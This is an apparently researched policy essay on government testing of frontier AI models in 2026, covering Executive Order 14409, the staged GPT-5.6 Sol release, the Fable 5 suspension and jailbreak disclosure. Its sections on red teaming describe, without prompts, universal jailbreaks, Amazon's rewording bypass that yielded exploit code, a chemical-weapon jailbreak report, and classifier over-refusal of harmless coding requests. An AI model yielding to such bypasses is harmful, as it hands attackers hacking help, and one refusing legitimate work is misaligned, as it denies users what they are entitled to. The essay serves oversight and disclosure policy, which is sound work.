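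On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about two a month since the first agreements. NIST's budget request forecast only four to eight public reports for 2027, so officials probably did not publish most results even before the White House intervened.

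Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies take part in the testing, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. A weapons expert can therefore check a model's answers against classified facts that he could not enter into a commercial chatbot. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had also renegotiated their agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the president's AI plan.

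CAISI soon removed the May announcement from its website. White House officials had told it to do so while they completed an executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Two people familiar with the centre's role told Transformer that the testing continued.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

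President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only one of several bodies they consult.
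2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines which models count as covered frontier models.
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Confidentiality and security terms protect the developer's secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, partly to help strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

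The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The order doesn't limit how long the partners' preview can last. If a full 30-day review were followed by a 13-day preview, the length of GPT-5.6 Sol's, the public would get the model 43 days after the government did. An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days, according to the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

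The benchmark covers only hacking, so the framework would not cover a model that could guide a beginner through making a biological virus but was poor at hacking. CAISI's own testing, however, also covers biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers might also decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the danger.

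The order also specifies that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not have created one without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped him if he had tried. But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and any developer deciding whether to volunteer for a review knows that officials can still use their powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline.

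### The unpublished framework

On August 3 the White House said that the framework had been complete by the deadline, but would not describe its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials went over it with industry the next day. The companies involved included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Three sources told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

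CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, and Conner found the same on October 13. At that point, it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

People familiar with the plans told Politico that the review would cover only American developers' most advanced products, according to Semafor. If so, it would leave out Chinese open-weight models, which UK AISI found to be only four to seven months behind the leading closed models at cyber tasks. Officials can download and test those models without anyone's permission, so the government would lose little information. But leaving them out would mean the framework could delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months at most.

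Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. In September the government sent it 132 pages of records with nearly all the substance blacked out. Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*) learned little from them except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel said it would keep seeking the framework through the lawsuit.

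### The release of GPT-5.6 Sol

The White House intervened in OpenAI's release before the framework existed. OpenAI had shown officials the model and planned to release it to everyone. Then the White House's cybersecurity and science offices raised concerns, according to a report in The Information that TechSpot relayed. On June 26 OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, whom the government approved one by one. The Next Web (2026) described this as the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

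OpenAI complied, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including people defending computer systems. The company said it was cooperating because this was the strongest path to a wide release within weeks. The administration approved the wide release on July 8, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and OpenAI released the model widely the next day.

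OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as High, one level below Critical, the company's top rating. In OpenAI's tests, the model found vulnerabilities and built parts of attacks but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to run an automated search for universal jailbreaks.

UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of the system card. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks, such as finding a vulnerability and developing an attack that uses it, and the jailbroken model seemed no worse at hacking. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and added defences against them. UK AISI expected that more red teaming would uncover similar jailbreaks.

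### What the tests changed

OpenAI fixed weaknesses that UK AISI had reported from its tests, and the release went ahead although both organisations had reason to think that more jailbreaks remained. This was not necessarily a mistake. By December 2025 UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so an official who required a model to have none would have rejected all of those systems.

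OpenAI's case for release therefore relied heavily on what the model could not do even after a jailbreak. This argument is less reassuring for an organization with weak defenses, such as a dentist's office, than for a large bank. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, had already completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company network.

It is much harder to say what the American tests changed. The White House reportedly wanted the delay to give intelligence agencies time to look for threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model, so it was not reacting to a failed test. Officials have not published what they found in those 13 days. Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the delay and the approval.

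The tests were useful for the decision to approve the model on July 8 only if a bad result would have extended the delay. In that case, they could have been well worth two weeks of lost sales. Even if the results had no bearing on the decision, the approved partners may have used the time to fix their own software. The White House could clarify whether the results mattered, without revealing any of them, by stating what finding would have led it to refuse approval.

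SecureBio, a private biosecurity group, was more open about its tests of the same model. After the limited release began, it measured how well the safeguards distinguished dangerous questions about biology from harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk questions and answered 99% of the safe ones, while the best systems refuse more than 90% of high-risk questions, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. An official could use that result to ask OpenAI for stronger safeguards, but it doesn't affect whether the June order covers the model, because coverage depends only on hacking ability.

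### UK AISI's influence and its access

UK AISI cannot block or delay a release, so its influence depends on developers, who fix the flaws it reports, and on its close links with the rest of the British government. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, according to Transformer.

The institute also publishes summaries of some of its findings. For example, it disclosed that its experts had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A hospital security manager who reads that knows not to rely on the model's refusals for protection.

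The US government has shown it can stop a release, but CAISI, which is part of that government, has had little say in how it uses this power. UK AISI's findings have had more visible effects, but developers can ignore them, and the institute can test a model only if its developer agrees. In September 2026 it became clear that the US government could also take that access away.

That month the White House ordered American companies to stop sharing their latest models with British safety officials, and Anthropic restricted UK AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. By October 11 the White House had reversed the decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. UK AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) gives this account, based on reporting by The Telegraph.

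The US government might reasonably want to examine a dangerous American model before a foreign government does. But even a rule that only required the British institute to test after the US government would shorten the institute's already brief access, which was less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The United States would also lose, since the publicly credited findings on GPT-5.6 Sol came from the British institute.

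### Who controls the American centre

In early June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the executive order into effect, according to the report in the Hindustan Times. Some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. Some were also annoyed that a new group would duplicate CAISI's work. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's role, while the White House adviser David Sacks warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow innovation. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together.

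The officials had presented the halt as a pause while they implemented the order. Members of Congress began asking about it in August, after the framework was complete, and in November the centre still wasn't publishing its research, according to ABC News.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Conflict-of-interest rules would be a better response than sudden dismissal to reasonable concerns about someone who had just left Anthropic judging its rivals' models.

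The White House can remove the director within days, which gives the director a reason to avoid findings that would displease it. The informal reporting line to the White House adds to this pressure. Critics have not yet shown that officials altered or toned down a finding, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice if they had, because the centre publishes no assessments.

The centre still helps to develop tests in public. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI, along with general results for about 30 models. On November 24 the centre published draft guidance on measuring uplift and invited comments until February 22, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The guidance could improve other people's tests, but it doesn't include particular models' results in the government's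 own tests.

### Reasons for secrecy

Publishing some test results would help attackers. If a report named the hospital software that a new model could break into, criminals would know what to target, and the hospitals might need months to replace that software.

Publishing the questions can also ruin a test. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI said that models overfit to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn those particular questions without gaining the general skill. Scale therefore kept DualChem's questions private.

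The NSA has another reason to be careful, because it breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, and a realistic hacking benchmark might reveal techniques it still uses. Semafor's columnist argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming, and that any government would want to keep that advantage private. He also doubts that officials are hiding much, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

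### Reasons against it

The same columnist concedes that governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars, and that using them to test AI does not inspire confidence. If anything, the immaturity of the science is a reason for more openness, because a new method is likely to contain mistakes that outsiders could find.

Such mistakes can be large, because the computing budget and the scoring of cheating can each change an estimate severalfold. If the NSA made a poor choice on either point, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and almost nobody outside the government would be able to notice. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, calls for checks against public benchmarks that people can interpret.

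Secrecy also makes it hard for a developer to contest a result. The Next Web describes the classified benchmarks and undisclosed thresholds as a gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. The LessWrong post says most employees of AI companies lack security clearances, so an engineer assigned to fix a model may not be allowed to know which test it failed.

Finally, officials who decide in secret can show favouritism. In his article for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Conner gives hypothetical examples of an administration that grants early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee, or approves one company's model while holding back a competitor's. Such cases are hard to rule out because the public has no rules to compare the decisions with.

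### Options between full publication and silence

The arguments for secrecy mostly concern the contents of tests. They give officials much less reason to hide how the process works or what they decided. A government could choose among several levels of openness:

| What the government publishes | What outsiders could check | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Every question, transcript and score | The whole test | Working attacks |
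| The method, number of tasks, computing budget and score | Whether the test was large and thorough enough | Roughly how capable the model is |
| A summary, after the developer has fixed the flaw | Whether testers found serious problems and how the developer responded | Which kinds of attack once worked |
| Only the rules and the release decision | Whether officials followed their own rules | Very little |

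Publishing the method and score would reveal many errors at little risk. In an invented example, a benchmark has 200 hacking tasks, a rule covers any model that can complete 60% of such tasks, and a new model completes 58% of them. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 65%, so the model could be on either side of the threshold. A statistician could identify this problem from the number of tasks, the threshold and the score, none of which would help an attacker.

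Delayed publication works well for ordinary software flaws but less well for jailbreaks. UK AISI expected to find more attacks like the ones OpenAI had fixed, so a detailed description could still help an attacker after the fix. A delay also makes the findings less useful, because developers may have replaced the model by the time they are published. The government could avoid much of this problem by publishing its method before it tests a model and then, on the day of release, a short summary that leaves out the attacks.

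Officials could also let a few outside scientists with security clearances rerun the classified benchmark and publish a judgement on whether it is sound. The June order already allows agencies to share their assessments with researchers "as appropriate". The scientists would need some protection from White House pressure for people to trust their approval. Having the National Academies choose them might provide it.

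Even a sound benchmark would be a poor basis for a release decision on its own. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends using any threshold only to pick out models for closer study. Officials would then test for dangerous capabilities, consider how widely the developer will distribute the model and whether it will publish the weights, and check whether later training has changed what the model can do.

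Executive Order 14409 cannot guarantee this openness, because it creates no right enforceable in court and a president can revoke it at any time. Congress could require agencies to publish their rules and a summary of each review, and let developers appeal to a judge. Conner recommends mandatory disclosure and judicial review of any government restriction on a model. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, so a developer could challenge a decision without making the test questions public.

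## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted who could use two of Anthropic's AI models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The restriction was the US government's first use of export controls against an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS. Officials acted one day after hearing that Amazon researchers had found a way past one model's safeguards.

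### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted organisations use the company's models to find and fix flaws in software. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

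Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and others attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. CNAS, citing the model card, reports that UK AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Both accounts can be true if that jailbreak worked only on a narrow range of requests.

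Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and a Glasswing partner. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found their bypass within days of the launch and that the company promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

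The two sides disagree about what happened on the morning of June 12. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Sources on Anthropic's side say the company had no warning before a 1 p.m. call that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national, in any country, use either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the order covered a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users. The letter did not explain the security concern, and Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal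 evidence of a jailbreak.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by June 16 the talks had reached an impasse. On June 26 the government let a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed in exchange to search for security risks and fix them, help write standards for later models, and tell the government when it saw malicious use (Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with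 computing power for testing and research.

### What the finding added to existing tools

The Amazon researchers reworded a request that Fable 5 had refused, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's statement on the night of the shutdown had described the vulnerabilities as few, minor and already known, without mentioning the exploit code.

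Anthropic then checked whether other models could do the same. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. This comparison of marginal risk indicates that the bypass gave attackers no capability they couldn't already get from a model that is free to download.

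Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly needed this result. Its post does not give the number of attempts or describe how much help each model received. The flaws also seem to have been easy to find, so the comparison does not show whether Fable 5 could find harder ones. Officials needed to know whether the same rewording would get Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such ability, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

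Anthropic showed the report to an outside reviewer, Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, once worked on security at Microsoft and has held two government advisory roles (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). She concluded that the model had helped repair insecure code, as defenders need it to do. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She also said that the researchers had been trying to reach the underlying model's abilities, and that turning its output into attack code would take several stages (Washington Examiner, *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*).

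Her opinion is better evidence than Anthropic's word alone. She says Anthropic is not paying her (The Atlantic, reproduced in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and she assessed a written report. There is no mention in these accounts of her rerunning the tests on Fable 5 or any other model.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to rescind the controls, arguing that other models, including GPT-5.5 and Chinese models, could review code for flaws in a similar way. The letter supports the general claim that such help was widely available, though many signatories may not have read Amazon's report. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration viewed Moussouris, who had reviewed the report, as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement had inflamed tensions. This objection to her politics did not address her technical judgement.

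CAISI examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. CAISI was no longer publishing its assessments, so the only public account of this judgement comes from Anthropic, which benefits from it. The judgement also covers the safeguards as a whole, which can be strong overall and still have a serious weakness.

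### The new classifier and what it cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the rare answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's evidence. The classifier therefore adds little protection against the attack in Amazon's report. It is useful if the technique would also have worked on harder targets, where Opus 4.8 is less capable. Anthropic needed the classifier to get its models back, regardless of how much it improved security.

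Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, she was too pessimistic about blocking this technique, but she was right that a fix would weaken the model. The new classifier refuses more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

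Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the classifier refuses. That number matters because attackers are presumably rare among programmers, so even a small error rate would affect many more honest users than criminals. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every million coding requests come from attackers using the technique. If the classifier stops 99 of them but also refuses an extra 1% of the harmless requests, it turns away about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for each malicious request it stops.

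Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

When Amazon reported its finding, the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

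Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. Breadth is how many different targets or tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models he needs to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily he could learn the technique. If capability gain is zero, assessors stop there and the jailbreak gets a 0. Otherwise, they add up the scores to get a level, which they can raise if they think the formula understates the danger but cannot lower.

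The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw at the time, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have rated as severe. A jailbreak that did so today would rate 0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

Here is how the axes apply to the Amazon report, as far as public information allows:

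| Axis | What is public | Where the information runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero for the reported flaws, by Anthropic's tests | Whether the technique works on flaws that other models cannot find |
| Breadth | Probably above zero, because it worked on more than one flaw | How many kinds of flaw and how many pieces of software it worked on |
| Ease of weaponization | The wording was simple, but people had to do further work by hand | How long that work took and how much skill it needed |
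| Discoverability | Probably high, because the technique was simple and the press soon described it | Whether anyone outside Amazon had found it before June 12 |

The rating depends almost entirely on the first row. If Anthropic's comparison is right and the technique unlocks nothing more, the finding rates 0, however simple the technique was. If the technique could have unlocked hacking skills that only Mythos has, its simplicity would make it one of the more serious jailbreaks, because a great many people could have used it.

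Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* notes that Anthropic, the company at the centre of the dispute, is trying to write the rules for the whole industry. This matters especially because the draft lets a developer close a case by showing that rival models are equally capable. However, researchers were recommending comparison with existing tools long before Anthropic had this reason to favour it. The draft has the usual weakness of a moving baseline, since the same jailbreak will rate lower as other models improve.

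CNAS proposes four axes, three of which roughly match Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks that a model carries out by itself. This is a useful addition because a model that will run a whole attack is much more dangerous than one that answers a single forbidden question.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, published version 1.0 of a very similar system. It scores each of four axes from 0 to 3 and also treats capability gain as the most important. The forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the system before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

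### Precaution or overreaction

Officials had good reason to be alarmed on June 12. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, yet it had since released one to the public with safeguards. A company that the administration called a "highly credible trusted partner" had got around those safeguards. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A suspension was also reversible, unlike a break-in at a bank. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the problem.

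This argument also explains why Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 did not persuade officials. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic's comparison covered what the bypass had produced so far, but the administration was worried about what else it might produce.

The opposing view is that the government took a drastic step before any independent party had compared the finding with a baseline. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, no frontier developer could release anything, because every model has such jailbreaks. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts think are impossible.

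The order was also badly matched to the danger. It restricted users by nationality, so an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to verify citizenship. It covered Mythos 5 too, although that model's partners already had it with fewer safeguards and had little need for a jailbreak. Earlier worries about who had access might explain that part of the order, but Amazon's finding doesn't. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reports that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. They also quote Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who says the order is on "very shaky legal ground" because the powers it relies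 on were not designed for models that people use over the internet.

Both views can be partly right, because the case for a suspension changes as information arrives. Suppose a day of exposure would cause a loss of 100 if the bypass unlocked Mythos-level hacking, and a day of suspension causes a loss of 5. Suspension then makes sense only if the chance that the bypass unlocked such hacking is above 5%. An official who puts that chance at 10% should suspend the model, since she expects to lose 10 a day by leaving it up. If testers then try the technique on harder targets and the chance falls to 2%, she should restore access the same day.

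On the public evidence, a suspension of a day or two was defensible, but 18 days of export controls were not. Anthropic had compared the finding with other models by the night of June 12, so a government team could probably have repeated the comparison over the weekend and added some harder targets. Classified test results might justify the longer suspension, but the government has not said it had any.

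### Where the route from finding to rule broke

Amazon's researchers got their result without legal trouble, and it reached a cabinet secretary within days of the launch, which is unusually fast for a security finding. But the result was misinterpreted.

If the suspension was a reasonable precaution, Anthropic made the mistake. It received the report first, judged it harmless and left the model running, so officials had to step in. The government would share some of the blame, since it knew about the launch beforehand and did not object.

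If the suspension was an overreaction, officials in Washington made the mistake. The finding went from a chief executive to the Treasury secretary, though judging jailbreaks is neither's job, and officials acted on it before establishing what it added to existing tools. CAISI's staff could have told them, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders.

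CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process for such reports. The two agencies would reproduce the attack, try it on other companies' models, rate its severity and match the response to the rating, from a simple patch up to cutting off public access. This would have helped whether the finding was serious or trivial, because a developer would find it harder to dismiss a serious finding that a government team had reproduced, and officials would learn within days if a finding was trivial. Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

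### What researchers may conclude

Researchers who find a narrow jailbreak now know that reporting it could take a product away from hundreds of millions of people. Some will be less willing to report, particularly if they depend on the developer for access or think the flaw is minor. An engineer at Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that some colleagues joked about their company having "snitched", while others were sorry that they never got to use Fable 5. This single anecdote from one company doesn't show that anyone has withheld a finding.

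Companies may conclude from the suspension that they can hurt a competitor by calling a senior official about a jailbreak, even a trivial one. The call about Fable 5 harmed Anthropic more in one day than a private report to the company would have done. No public evidence shows that Amazon had this motive, and as a large investor in Anthropic it had money to lose. But rivals have a reason to try the tactic as long as officials cannot quickly tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one.

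Outside reviewers have reason for caution too. After Moussouris read a technical report and gave her opinion of it, an unnamed source discussed her politics with the press. Anthropic's HackerOne programme gives people who find jailbreaks a clearer place to report them, but it offers nothing to an expert whom a company asks to check the government's interpretation of the evidence.

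## Reporting flaws and incidents to developers and governments

Amazon's finding about Fable 5 reached the government when the company's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. Most researchers don't have that kind of access, so they need a standard procedure for reporting flaws. Software security uses coordinated disclosure, but that procedure suits AI models poorly. Several governments have begun to require reports from developers, though mostly about harm that has already happened.

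### How coordinated disclosure works for software

Suppose a researcher finds that a clinic's booking software will show her any patient's appointments if she changes a number in the web address. She would usually proceed like this:

1. She writes down how to reproduce the flaw and sends this privately to the software's maker.
2. The maker confirms the flaw, and the two sides agree on an embargo, often about 90 days, during which neither publishes it.
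3. The maker's engineers write a patch, and clinics install it.
4. The researcher and the maker publish the details, and she gets the credit. If the maker has ignored her, she can publish anyway when the embargo ends, which gives the maker a reason to hurry.

A researcher can turn to a coordinator if several companies' products share the flaw or the maker doesn't answer. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute, has done this work since 1988. It receives reports, arranges fixes among the affected companies and publishes advisories, so no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

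The procedure also works for conventional software flaws in AI products, because the companies that make them can change the code. In July 2026 the security company Wiz disclosed GhostApproval, a flaw affecting six AI coding assistants. A malicious code project could mislead a user into approving a change to a file outside the project, which could let an attacker run code on the user's computer. According to *Policy Pulse*, Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed it, while Augment and Windsurf were still working on it that month. Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability, but had added a relevant warning nine days before receiving Wiz's report.

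### Why it suits AI models badly

Developers can respond to a jailbreak by retraining the model or adding a classifier, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, but there is no faulty line of code to correct, and a reworded attack may still get through. This makes it unclear when a disclosure embargo should end.

Google has cited this difficulty as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, saying that a fix "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), pointing out that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Anthropic's classifier is evidence for their view, if it works as well as the company claims. A developer can quickly block a known technique even if it cannot rule out the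 next one, so the difficulty Google cites is a poor reason to refuse reports.

A jailbreak can also work on several developers' models. The researcher should then tell all of them, but a contract may prevent this. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and both require participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to disclose even a resolved jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer. A company that buys a jailbreak could fix its own model while its rivals' models remain vulnerable.

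Researchers who find a jailbreak often have no one to report it to. As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they had. Google relies on buttons inside its product, such as a thumbs-down, where users cannot describe the method and get no confirmation that anyone has read the complaint.

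In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. He didn't know whether the company had acted on his report, so he couldn't judge when it would be safe to publish.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has much better terms, although it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a nondisclosure agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to political pressure after the shutdown of Fable 5. That is plausible, but there is also a security reason for treating the subjects differently. People can use a published hacking technique to defend their computers, but a recipe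 for a nerve agent helps almost nobody except an attacker.

### Standard reports and a shared clearinghouse

In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by Longpre and other researchers, proposed a common system for reporting AI flaws. Two of its co-authors, Cohen and Sherrets, summarise the proposal in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. They list standardised flaw reports, clear rules of engagement with a safe harbor for researchers, and a central hub that collects and analyses the reports.

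A standard form helps developers reproduce flaws and officials compare reports. The statement "The chatbot explained how to make a poison" gives a developer little information. A report is far more useful if it includes the model version, the date, the exact prompts, how often the attack worked (for example, in 14 of 20 attempts), and whether it also worked on another company's model.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to let researchers describe their work in general terms once a flaw is fixed or a deadline passes, and share their findings with governments and other affected developers. Nondisclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers. Companies would also publish their standards for grading jailbreaks, as Anthropic and its partners have begun to do for hacking, and let an independent expert hear appeals. Reporting programmes would run all year instead of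 for a month or two.

Later, an independent clearinghouse would take over much of the work. It would check who the researchers are, grade their findings, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would also publish how many jailbreaks researchers had found in each model, how serious they were and how long the developer took to fix them. Officials could use those figures to decide whether the law needs a deadline for fixes without having to see any working jailbreak prompts.

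Part of a system for reporting AI flaws already exists. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports on AI flaws to CERT/CC. The tool is at an early stage, and developers don't have to respond to the reports.

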